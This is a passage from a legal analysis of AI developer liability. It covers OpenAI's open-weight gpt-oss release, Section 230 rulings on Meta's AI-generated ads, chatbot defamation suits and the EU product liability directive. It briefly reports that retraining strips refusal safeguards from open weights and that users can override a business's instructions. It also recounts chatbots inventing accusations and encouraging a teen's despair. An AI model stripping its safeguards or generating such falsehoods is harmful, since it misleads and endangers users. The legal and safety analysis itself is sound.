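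For the kinds of harm in most of the lawsuits so far, a bigger gap is that OpenAI tested the altered versions for technical skills, such as biology, hacking and AI research, but not for how they treat vulnerable users. The model card reports that in realistic conversations involving suicidal intent, about 95% of answers from gpt-oss-120b as released were acceptable, compared with 86% for o4-mini, one of OpenAI's hosted models. But the team's objection to testing only the released version applies here too, because OpenAI's own retraining brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while leaving the model's general abilities intact.

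Suppose someone builds a companion app on a version of gpt-oss without its safeguards, and the app encourages a teenager's suicide. OpenAI's biology tests would not be a defense against the family's claim, and its retraining experiment would show that it knew the safeguards could be removed. OpenAI would do better to argue that people could already download other models without safeguards, and that whoever removed the safeguards from gpt-oss, or sold the app to teenagers, was much more at fault.

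The tests could also affect other developers. If a company releases a similarly powerful model after only counting how often it refuses harmful requests, a plaintiff can point to OpenAI's work as proof that a better method existed. But a university releasing a weak model could still reasonably skip a million-dollar simulated attack, because the possible harm is much smaller.

### Marginal risk

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. If a criminal can get equally good help from another free download, withholding a new model doesn't protect anyone, and other people lose the use of it. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company would have no meaningful way to intervene once the weights were public.

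OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible before comparing it with competing models, but did not do the same to those models. The comparison was cautious in this respect, because it probably overstated how much danger gpt-oss would add.

The answer also depended on timing. SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1, the strongest open model available when SecureBio began its evaluation. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, and OpenAI found them competitive with its altered model. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss before they appeared, the same model would have looked like a larger advance over existing open models. Once gpt-oss was public, the next developer could include it when comparing its own model with those already available.

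Small steps can therefore add up. Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous when it scores 70 on some test, and the best open model scores 46. Eight developers then release models one after another, each scoring three points above the previous best. Each developer can truthfully say it added only three points, but the eighth model scores 70. Wallace and colleagues warn about this problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well. The High threshold is based on absolute risk, since it doesn't move when a competitor releases a stronger model.

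A fixed threshold can still be set at the wrong level. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should set a lower threshold for open models, because filters and access controls can reduce some of a hosted model's risk after release. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer, so the proposal does not come only from companies that sell closed models. OpenAI kept the same threshold but tested a version of its model that it had deliberately made more dangerous, which has a similar effect to lowering the threshold if the simulated attacker is realistic.

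Other open models soon surpassed gpt-oss. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, beat OpenAI's hosted GPT-5 on many reasoning benchmarks, and that Kimi K2.5 set records for searching and browsing in January 2026. Zhang also cites estimates that open models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. People were still downloading gpt-oss-120b millions of times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, but they had a growing number of alternatives.

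These later models shouldn't affect whether OpenAI was careless, because negligence law judges a decision by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. But they could affect causation, because OpenAI, like Stability AI, could argue that a criminal who used its model in 2026 would otherwise have used someone else's.

A court might reject that argument, since every developer could make it and the victim would then recover from none of them. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire started by a railway engine may have merged with another fire before it burned the plaintiff's property. Minnesota's Supreme Court held that the railway could be liable even if the other fire alone would have destroyed the property. The comparison is imperfect because both fires may have reached the property, while a model the criminal never used played no part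 in the harm. But the case shows that courts sometimes relax the usual test of causation when that test would let each of several wrongdoers escape liability by blaming the others.

### Filtering, tamper resistance and staged release

Retraining can remove a refusal because the model still has the knowledge needed to answer. Filtering the training data is meant to keep that knowledge out of the model. OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, apparently with little effect. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but had not had its biology data cut in the same way, and found the two about equally good at biology.

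Other teams have had more success. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has significantly reduced some models' knowledge of dangerous biology. One team's filter needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. The evidence so far suggests filtering works best when it removes a whole area of science. It does much less to prevent simpler behaviour, such as using toxic language or complying with harmful requests. Nobody knows how well it can separate offensive from defensive hacking.

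Filtering may therefore be a sensible precaution against a model that could help make a biological weapon, but it would probably have done little to protect Adam Raine, because a model doesn't need specialist knowledge to encourage a user's despair. Even for biology, the mixed results make it hard to say that reasonable care requires any particular filter yet. It would be harder to defend a developer that trained a very capable model without trying any filtering, since filtering can be inexpensive.

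Researchers are also working on tamper resistance, which is training that makes safeguards harder to remove. Since enough retraining can undo any safeguard, Casper and colleagues think the realistic aim is to make removal slow and expensive. Fewer people could then remove the safeguards, and a developer would have a better argument that the modifier was mainly responsible for the result. But Tse and colleagues point out that one person who succeeds can share the altered model with everyone else.

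Staged release is perhaps the most promising of these precautions, because it postpones the loss of control. A developer gives people partial access first, watches for unexpected uses, and can change the safeguards or cancel the open release. OpenAI did something like this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, releasing four increasingly powerful sizes over nine months. During a trial through an API, the developer would have most of the control it has over a hosted model. The trial could show, for example, whether safeguards weaken in long conversations. It would reveal less about deliberate attacks, since anyone planning to retrain the weights could wait for their release.

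*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) goes further and would make the degree of openness depend on how well a developer has shown that a model is safe. The main practical difficulty, which the paper also identifies, is that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

A developer can also warn the people who will use its weights. In its model card, OpenAI says that some businesses will need to add their own safeguards to match the protection of its hosted services. It also says that gpt-oss is worse than o4-mini at following a business's instructions when a user tries to override them. In one test of this, gpt-oss-120b kept to the business's instructions 78% of the time and o4-mini 92%. If an app maker ignored this warning and relied on instructions alone, a jury could put more of the fault on the app maker.

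If OpenAI learned of a serious flaw in gpt-oss after release, it could still announce the flaw and publish a corrected version. American product liability law sometimes requires a seller to warn customers about dangers it discovers after a sale. Negligence law could reasonably require the same of a developer that gives its model away. Many users would never see the warning, and some would ignore it, but publishing it would take very little effort.

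### Whether open release deserves special treatment

*Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) argues that giving a model away, as OpenAI does with gpt-oss, should not protect its developer from being sued, though many people assume that it does. Choi compares this assumption to charitable immunity, an old doctrine under which American charities, including hospitals, owed nothing to people they carelessly injured, because they were doing good. Courts began to abandon the doctrine in the 1940s, and most states have since abolished or limited it. Choi argues that the public benefits of a free model likewise should not excuse its developer from taking care.

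Choi (2025) makes a similar argument about free software in *Tainted Source Code*, comparing it to donated food and blood. Judges did not treat a donor's generosity as a defence. Legislatures later created limited protections, such as a 1996 federal statute that shields people who donate food in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent or intend harm. On this view, legislators would decide whether to exempt open models, and they could attach conditions.

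Supporters of open release reply that its benefits are unusually large and go mostly to people the developer doesn't know. Tse and colleagues mention easier safety research and less concentrated control over AI. They add that outsiders can check a developer's claims about its model, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own computers, and people can adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect.

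Some of these benefits are plausible for gpt-oss. On a test of health conversations, gpt-oss-120b did nearly as well as o3, and a clinic can run it without sending patients' records to OpenAI. But Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open models and had to infer those effects from research on open science and ordinary open-source software. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) write that large technology companies can also use openness to entrench their power, and that America's adversaries can use it to avoid years of expensive development.

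A jury in a negligence case can already weigh these benefits, so developers don't need an exemption to have them considered. The better argument for an exemption is that being sued is expensive even for a defendant who wins. OpenAI can afford a long trial over gpt-oss, but a university laboratory or a volunteer who improves an open model may decide that publishing isn't worth the risk.

Legislators could address this concern without exempting everyone. The EU's product liability rules, for instance, exempt open-source software supplied non-commercially. Legislators could also follow the food-donation law and protect developers who have tested an altered version of their model and published the results, unless they were grossly negligent. This would give small developers some certainty, and people who are harmed could still bring a claim against a company that ignored its own alarming results.

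Another view is that responsibility should pass, along with control, to the people who use or build on a technology. Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web software Drupal, defends a version of this view in *Responsibility follows control*, on dri.es. He argues that if someone uses Drupal to run a fraudulent website, that person is responsible and the Drupal project is not. Similarly, a business that builds an AI agent decides what data the agent can reach and which actions need a person's approval, so it should answer for those choices.

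Buytaert still assigns developers some responsibility, because they control training, testing and the decision to release. He accepts that releasing a catastrophically dangerous model could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control. He would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open model had reached that point, though he thought one eventually would.

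So Buytaert and Choi are closer than they first appear, because both would expect a developer to take care before release. They would probably differ more over ordinary crimes such as fraud, for which Buytaert mainly holds the criminal responsible. His approach works well when an app maker gives an agent reckless permissions, but less well when the danger was already in the weights and the app maker had no practical way to find it. It may also reward a developer for giving up control.

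### Suppliers of tools that others misuse

Developers of open models can also point to three recent US Supreme Court decisions that refused to hold suppliers liable for other people's wrongdoing. None was about AI or was decided under ordinary negligence law.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), which Judge Conway distinguished in the *Garcia* case, arose from a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub that killed 39 people. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal anti-terrorism statute for letting ISIS use their services. According to the Court's summary in Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. The Court considered the companies' failure to remove ISIS largely passive, and the family had identified no duty requiring a communications service to cut off customers after discovering that they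 were using it illicitly.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government sued American gun companies over weapons that dealers had sold to traffickers. A 2005 federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) explains that the statute has an exception for a company that knowingly breaks a law on selling or marketing guns and thereby causes the harm. Mexico argued that the exception applied because the manufacturers had aided the dealers' illegal sales. The Supreme Court unanimously found Mexico's allegations insufficient, so the statute barred the suit. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote that a manufacturer is "not an accomplice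 to every unaffiliated retailer" that it fails to stop from breaking the law.

*Cox v. Sony* (2026) concerned an internet provider whose customers were illegally sharing music. Cox received 163,148 notices of infringement in roughly two years. According to Sony, it cut off only 32 customers for infringement in that period, while disconnecting hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court reversed the judgment. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's copyright infringement only if it intended its service for that purpose, and that knowing some customers will infringe is not enough. A plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

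All three decisions were about when a company becomes responsible for helping with somebody else's wrong, which requires intent or knowing participation. Under those rules, OpenAI would have little to fear over gpt-oss, because it offered the models to everyone, did not encourage crime and trained them to refuse dangerous requests, and they have many lawful uses. But negligence is about the defendant's own carelessness and requires neither intent nor knowing participation. The radio station in *Weirum* was liable even though it didn't want anyone to drive recklessly.

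*Smith & Wesson* is the least applicable case to AI developers. Mexico had pleaded negligence, as Celis (2025) notes, but the Court did not decide whether the gun makers had been careless, because the statute protected them either way. AI developers have no such statute. Before Congress passed the gun makers' statute, state courts disagreed about similar claims. New York's highest court held in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001) that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, partly because the connection between the makers and the victims was so remote. Two years later Indiana's Supreme Court let the city of Gary pursue gun companies for negligence and public nuisance.

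*Taamneh* may help developers more, because the Court's remark about duty resembles the ordinary rule that nobody has to control a third party. That remark fits hosted services best, since they can cut off a customer and may fail to do so. A developer who publishes weights has taken an active step, so a plaintiff can argue that the developer created the danger. The developer can answer that offering a general tool to everyone is no worse than creating email or mobile phones, which the Court used as comparisons. But Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson stressed in a concurrence, quoted by Akerman, that the decision was "narrow in important respects".

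The conflict with negligence is clearest in *Cox*. The company knew which accounts were infringing copyright and could have disconnected them, yet it was not liable. Under the rule on negligent entrustment, a supplier is liable for knowingly continuing to supply a dangerous person. The two rules can coexist because *Cox* interprets the Copyright Act, and the losses in copyright cases are financial. A court has little reason to extend *Cox* to a child's death.

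The decision will matter more when an AI model's users copy protected songs or pictures. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) says it will probably make it harder to hold AI companies liable for such copying. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had restricted liability unnecessarily.

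These cases would also protect some modifiers much less than the original developer. A person who retrains an open model to undress people in photographs, and advertises it for that use, has both tailored the tool to that use and encouraged it. That person could be liable even under a test as narrow as *Cox*'s, while the developer of the general model might not be.

State judges deciding whether an AI developer owes a duty do not have to follow any of the three decisions, but they may share the concern behind them. A company that supplies a useful tool to millions of people could face unlimited claims if it had to answer for everything they did with it. A judge could address that concern by allowing only claims about a specific precaution that the developer should have taken before release. The victim of a criminal who used gpt-oss would then also have to show, for example, that OpenAI had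 skipped a test that would have revealed the danger, or had seen a bad result and published the weights anyway.

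## Platform immunity and generated content: Bouck and Suddeth v. Meta

A plaintiff who can name a precaution that an online company should have taken may still lose because of Section 230. Before Congress passed it in 1996, courts had held that a service which removed some offensive posts could be liable for the ones it missed, according to *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Those earlier decisions gave services a reason not to moderate at all. Under Section 230, a service can remove other people's posts or leave them up without becoming liable as their publisher. The law is harder to apply to AI because a chatbot's answer isn't obviously another person's post.

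### The three elements and material contribution

The defence has three elements. The defendant must provide or use an "interactive computer service", a term that covers almost any website or app. The claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information. And that information must come from another "information content provider". The US District Court for the Northern District of California explained in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that the defendant must show all three.

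The third element is the main difficulty for AI companies. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Several people can therefore be providers of the same content, and a service that is partly responsible for it loses the defence even if someone else created most of it.

Read literally, this would apply to a website that corrects a user's spelling. Courts instead ask whether the service materially contributed to whatever makes the content unlawful. The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's 2008 decision on Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates. The site made users answer questions about protected characteristics, such as their sex, from a drop-down menu, which allegedly broke housing discrimination law. *Defamation by chatbot* (Baughman, 2026) describes how the site lost its protection for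 those questions. The court still protected it over an open comments box, where some users had written discriminatory things without prompting from the site.

### Two frauds before the same judge

On 24 March 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg, who also has the Soelberg case against OpenAI, applied this test in two proposed class actions against Meta. In both, criminals used adverts on Facebook and Instagram to draw people into WhatsApp groups, then urged them there to buy shares in a small Chinese company. The share price later collapsed.

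The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* had bought the shares. They alleged that the criminals used three of Meta's advertising tools. *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes these tools in long extracts from the ruling. Flexible Format chose the images and layout that Meta predicted would work best. Dynamic Creative mixed an advertiser's pictures and text into new combinations. Advantage+ Creative used generative AI to write new text and alter the images. The tools allegedly produced at least 86 variations of adverts in which Savita Subramanian, a well-known market analyst at Bank of America, supposedly offered free stock tips.

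Meta argued that these tools were neutral and that the criminals had supplied all the offending content. Seeborg disagreed, citing a Reuters journalist's experiment with Advantage+ Creative. The journalist asked for an advert about "making 10% weekly returns". The tool produced that and added a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system", which the journalist had not written. Seeborg held that such language was Meta's creation, even though the tool would not have produced it without the advertiser's idea. Section 230 therefore did not block the claims at this stage.

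The experiment is evidence of what the tool could do, but not of what it did for these criminals, so at trial the plaintiffs would have needed to prove which false statements Meta's software had written. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, observes that offering AI enhancements was enough to lose the defence "relatively easily", and thinks many company boards should worry.

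The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta* were financial professionals whose identities the scammers had stolen. John Suddeth, an adviser in Florida, had appeared in adverts for Pheton, a company that lost about 90% of its value within minutes. He and the others argued that Meta had helped develop the adverts by using its algorithms to target and amplify them. But their complaint said the scammers had made the adverts themselves and uploaded them.

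Seeborg held that amplification was only a way of spreading someone else's content. He relied on two Ninth Circuit decisions. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a mother could not sue a website that had recommended groups and sent notifications to her son, who died after buying drugs through the site. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), an underage boy could not sue a dating app for matching him with men who assaulted him. Seeborg dismissed the *Suddeth* complaint, mostly under Section 230, but gave the plaintiffs 21 days to amend it.

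The two groups of criminals may well have used the same tools, so the different results could come more from what the lawyers alleged than from what Meta did. Adding Advantage+ Creative to the *Suddeth* complaint still might not have been enough, because those plaintiffs mainly complained of false endorsement, and software that improves a sales pitch doesn't choose whose likeness to use without permission. But in *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the same court let an impersonated businessman sue because Meta's tools had allegedly helped determine how the adverts looked, so the material contribution test is evidently flexible.

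### Why the Bouck plaintiffs still lost

Plaintiffs who defeat a Section 230 defence must still prove the rest of their case, and at first the *Bouck* plaintiffs did well on that too. Seeborg let their negligence claim proceed without a special relationship, because Meta had allegedly done more than stand by while others committed fraud. He also let it proceed even though their losses were purely financial, which the law professor who wrote the Volokh Conspiracy post thinks was a mistake under California law.

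Judge Seeborg's ruling on knowledge could also matter for chatbots. Meta said it had not known what was in the adverts because its review was largely automated. He replied that Meta had chosen to use software and could not then plead ignorance. This is one answer to the question in the ChatGPT cases of whether a company knows what only its classifier has detected. Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, calls the judge's treatment of knowledge superficial. The judge's reasoning is persuasive for adverts so absurd that anyone glancing at them would have been suspicious, but less so for a private conversation that a classifier has flagged.

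On 11 June Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, a 1998 federal statute that bars most state-law class actions over false statements connected with buying or selling nationally traded securities. The plaintiffs had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped create the false statements. But if those statements led them to buy the shares, the statute barred the case, and if they didn't, Meta's contribution had not caused the losses. In July another judge in the same district followed Seeborg in two similar cases.

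The plaintiffs could still bring a claim under federal securities law, but Goldman doubts they will. The Supreme Court held in *Central Bank of Denver* (1994) that private investors can't sue someone merely for aiding a securities fraud, so the plaintiffs would have to prove that Meta committed the fraud itself.

This obstacle applies only to securities class actions, so Adam Raine's parents, for example, don't face it. The dismissal also left the March ruling's reasoning intact, and other judges can adopt it but don't have to.

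### Chatbots, apps and downloadable weights

A chatbot might falsely tell a user that a neighbour is a convicted thief. The company running it provides an interactive computer service, and a defamation claim treats the company as the speaker, so the defence depends on whether the accusation came from someone else. If the model made it up, the company was at least partly responsible for creating it. On Goldman's reading of *Bouck*, new material that a model produces has no protection, while text it copies word for word from a user or website may still have some. A chatbot that accurately quotes a defamatory article would therefore be easier to defend than one that adds an accusation while summarising it.

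That is still more an argument than settled law. Baughman, whose firm represents a plaintiff suing Google, wrote in February 2026 that no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to generated output. In August, the law firm Crowell & Moring still described whether Section 230 covers AI summaries and chatbot answers as a question of first impression in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). *Bouck* came closest, but it concerned adverts that other people had commissioned and published.

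*US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) suggests that the claims against xAI could produce a clearer answer. In *Amy v. Apple* (2025), victims of child abuse sued over images that other people had stored on Apple's servers, and the judge saw problems with their claims because of Section 230 (Goldman, 2026, *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*). Part of that case relied on the same federal law that the Jane Does are using, but Grok allegedly made the images of them. Under the reasoning in *Bouck*, xAI would struggle to call those images somebody else's content, even though a user supplied the photograph and the request.

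An app company using a hosted model could argue that Section 230 protects it because another company's model wrote the words. FoloToy could call OpenAI the information content provider for what Kumma told PIRG's testers. This argument might work for a company that passes on a model's answers unchanged, but it would be much harder to make for one that wrote the app's personality or told the model to keep users talking. The model's developer can't rely on blaming the app company either, since both can be partly responsible for the same sentence. No court seems to have decided how Section 230 applies between the two.

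A website that stores other people's weights fits the statute better. Someone else uploads the file, and a claim that the site should have removed it treats the site as a publisher. Hugging Face could probably rely on Section 230 even for the models it left online despite requests to remove them, because courts have held since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) that a complaint doesn't end the protection. This conclusion is an inference from older cases, which no ruling has applied to model weights. Section 230 also has exceptions, including for federal criminal law.

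The closest case involves EZ Lynk, which ran an online store for software that changes how a vehicle performs. Some of the software switched off emissions controls, and the US government sued. In August 2025 the Second Circuit, the federal appeal court in New York, refused EZ Lynk immunity at the pleading stage because it had allegedly worked with makers of the emissions software before the store opened. Goldman objects that every app store works with developers to make their software compatible. He has a point, but a court could distinguish general technical help from recruiting people to make something illegal. A site that only accepts uploads should be fairly safe, but one that invited people to build models for undressing women, and helped test them, would look a lot like EZ Lynk.

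Section 230 gives the least help to a developer whose open weights run on someone else's computer. The developer created the weights, so a claim that it trained or released them carelessly concerns its own conduct, not the publication of another person's work. The developer might argue that the picture or text came from the person who typed the request, and that argument is stronger for a heavily modified model. But the model supplies most of what is in the picture or text. Here too, these are only arguments, and no court has ruled on them.

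Section 230 fits badly with the idea that responsibility should follow control, because its protection depends on who created the content. Hugging Face has more control over the models on its site than Stability AI has over copies of Stable Diffusion, yet Hugging Face has a much stronger defence.

### Does generated output deserve some protection?

The best case for protection rests on the user's conduct. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, criticising *Bouck*, argue that a generative tool works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers, and that its output depends on what they request. They see no reason to treat it differently from older keyword-suggestion tools, which courts protected even when the company knew that some advertisers were breaking the law. Jess Miers, a law professor interviewed in Brown's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), finds it hard to justify liability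 where a user deliberately gets round a company's reasonable safeguards.

The statute's wording and purpose give this view some support. The services it covers include software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which fairly describes a chatbot summarising a web page. Congress also didn't want a service to be worse off for removing some harmful posts, and a developer that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests might reasonably ask for the same treatment.

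The passage about digesting content helps identify who can use the defence, but it doesn't make a model's inventions somebody else's words. Baran and colleagues are right that the tool works the same way whatever its user's purpose. That may not be enough, because in the Reuters experiment the journalist asked for one promise and the tool added others. Some AI companies may say that a model only remixes what other people have written. The law professor Eugene Volokh answers that people also write by rearranging words they have met before, and they are still liable for defamation.

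Volokh also points out that immunity for false AI statements could leave the victim with nobody to sue. The victim of a defamatory Facebook post can at least try to sue whoever wrote it, but nobody can sue a chatbot. Chris Cox, one of the two congressmen who wrote Section 230, has said that the law would not protect what ChatGPT creates, although an opinion he gave after the law passed doesn't bind a court.

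A developer that took proper care is already not liable for negligence when a user defeats good safeguards, but it may have to fight an expensive lawsuit to establish that. Miers expects a new immunity designed for generative AI, and Brown opposes bills that would leave generative AI without any protection. Unlike Section 230, a new law could make immunity conditional on decent safeguards.

### Claims about design

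Plaintiffs had found a way around Section 230 before chatbots became popular. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of young men killed in a car crash sued the company behind Snapchat. One of the app's filters displayed a user's speed over a photo or video, and many users allegedly believed they would be rewarded for recording 100 miles an hour. One of the men had opened the filter shortly before their car left the road at more than 110. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar the claim, because Snap could have designed a safer app without monitoring or changing anything its users posted. The parents were suing over an incentive to drive dangerously, much like the family in *Weirum*.

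Thousands of lawsuits now use this approach against social media companies. The plaintiffs accuse Meta and others of encouraging addiction, failing to check ages and doing too little to protect teenagers. The federal judge in charge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, has let claims over some features proceed and barred claims over others to the extent that they concern publishing other people's posts. In a separate case in Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health. Meta asked the judge in June 2026 to overturn the verdict, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms themselves (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*).

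Courts disagree about whether platform immunity covers algorithmic recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, a federal appeal court, allowed a claim that TikTok's algorithm had shown a child a video of a dangerous "blackout challenge", treating the recommendations as TikTok's own expression. The Fourth Circuit and a New York appeal court have since protected such algorithms, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). *Suddeth* follows the view more protective of platforms.

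Meta's argument about other people's content is less useful to a chatbot company, whose own model writes most of what the user reads. That may be why early chatbot cases have concentrated on design and duty of care, as Quinn Emanuel observes, with little discussion of Section 230. Relying on the First Amendment could also make a Section 230 defence harder, because a company that calls a model's output its own protected speech can't easily say that someone else was the speaker.

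On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed appeals by Meta and TikTok in the social media litigation. It held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not give companies a right to avoid being sued, so they normally can't appeal until the case is over. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Section 230 stories* that the law's main value was getting weak cases dismissed early. Trial judges can still dismiss cases early, as Seeborg did in *Suddeth*. But a company that loses at that stage, even one with a good defence, may have to pay for the whole trial before it can appeal, which will give some defendants a reason to settle.

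### Defamation without immunity

Two defamation cases show how ordinary fault rules work when Section 230 doesn't decide the matter. A private person generally has to prove that the defendant was at least negligent about whether the statement was true. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

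In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and received the false answer that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon found the error and never published the claim. Walters sued OpenAI and lost without a trial in May 2025. According to Quinn Emanuel, the court held that no reasonable reader would have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings. It also found that OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and had shown neither negligence nor malice.

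The result seems right, because the only known reader didn't believe the accusation. The reasoning about warnings would be more worrying if courts applied it widely. Companies sell chatbots as useful sources of information, and a general notice that they make mistakes doesn't help users identify which answers are wrong. For a similar reason, the tribunal in *Moffatt* refused to let Air Canada rely on a link to the correct policy.

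Companies may find it harder to avoid liability for AI search summaries. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that Google's AI Overview showed potential customers a claim that the state's attorney general had sued it, citing sources that contained no such claim. A Munich court has temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers. The court treated the AI Overview as Google's own content, as Glyn Moody reports in Techdirt's *Liability stories*. Section 230 doesn't apply in Germany, but the court's reasoning resembles Seeborg's in *Bouck*.

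The activist Robby Starbuck has a better-documented complaint than Walters, but he faces a harder standard if the court treats him as a public figure. He says Google's models repeatedly invented accusations against him, including sexual assault and a criminal record. He complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, then wrote to Google's legal department in July and August 2025. All 22 statements he is suing over came after those letters, and Google does not claim they are true.

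Google did not rely on Section 230 when it asked a Delaware court to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. It argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged damage, publication to other people or actual malice. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused, stressing that she was applying established defamation law and Delaware's minimal standard for complaints (Adams, 2026). She did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for the purposes of the motion that it can.

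Some of Starbuck's evidence came from the chatbot. Its output allegedly included claims that 2,843,917 people had received false statements about him and that Google had deliberately built in a bias against its executives' political opponents. Google replied that he can't argue that its AI routinely produces falsehoods and then rely on its output as evidence. That is a good reply, because a model can generate a false statistic about itself as easily as a false criminal conviction. According to Claims Journal, Adams thought the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before the two sides had exchanged evidence.

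Starbuck's warnings to Google are much better evidence. A company that keeps serving a model after someone has shown it a false statement the model made can't say it had no reason to doubt that statement. But a warning about one false statement doesn't necessarily give the company notice of the next, and Adams did not know exactly what the letters had said. Starbuck may therefore have to show that Google knew its models were repeatedly producing serious accusations about him and did little to stop them.

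The complaint mentions Gemma as well as Gemini, and Google releases Gemma with open weights. His warnings would be much weaker evidence that Google was at fault for the output of a copy of Gemma on somebody's laptop, because Google can't correct that copy.

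## The European Union's rule: liability tied to the manufacturer's control

A developer can correct a hosted model but not a downloaded copy. American courts have barely begun to decide how much that difference matters, but the European Union has written it into legislation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by defective products, without proof that anyone was careless. It covers software, and how long a manufacturer is liable for new defects depends on how long it keeps control of the product.

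A directive sets out what the 27 member states' own laws must achieve, so an injured person will sue under national law, such as Hungary's or Germany's. This directive covers products that first go on the EU market from 9 December 2026. Its original wording was "after 9 December", but the 1985 directive it replaces covers only products supplied before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on the day itself. A correction in May 2026 brought those products under the new directive.

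The starting date is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a teddy bear. The adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), includes recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles. According to the recitals, an update that substantially modifies software makes it a new product on the day of the update. ChatGPT has been available since 2022, but a big enough change could bring it under the new rules. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, so someone injured by an unaltered copy in 2028 may have to rely on the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether that directive covers software.

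### Software, information and defects

OpenAI's argument in California that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product would probably fail under the new directive. The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, even if it is supplied as a subscription service, and the recitals give AI systems as an example. A company that develops an AI system is its manufacturer.

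Information is not a product, however. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a painful skin reaction, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

A developer could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is also just information. But unlike a newspaper, which prints advice that somebody wrote, a model generates advice when it runs, and according to the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution". The argument seems strongest when a chatbot gets a single fact wrong and weakest when it encourages a teenager's despair for weeks, which looks more like a fault in how the software behaves. European courts will have to distinguish design from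 content, much as Judge Conway did in *Garcia*.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is closer to the American consumer-expectation test than to the risk-utility test, because it depends on what the public at large may expect. Courts must also consider the needs of the intended users and any foreseeable use, including some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The terms OpenAI relied on in *Raine*, which prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm, would therefore probably carry little weight.

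A developer also can't avoid liability by arguing that its model is unpredictable. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". But releasing a safer model doesn't by itself prove that the previous one was defective.

### What counts as control

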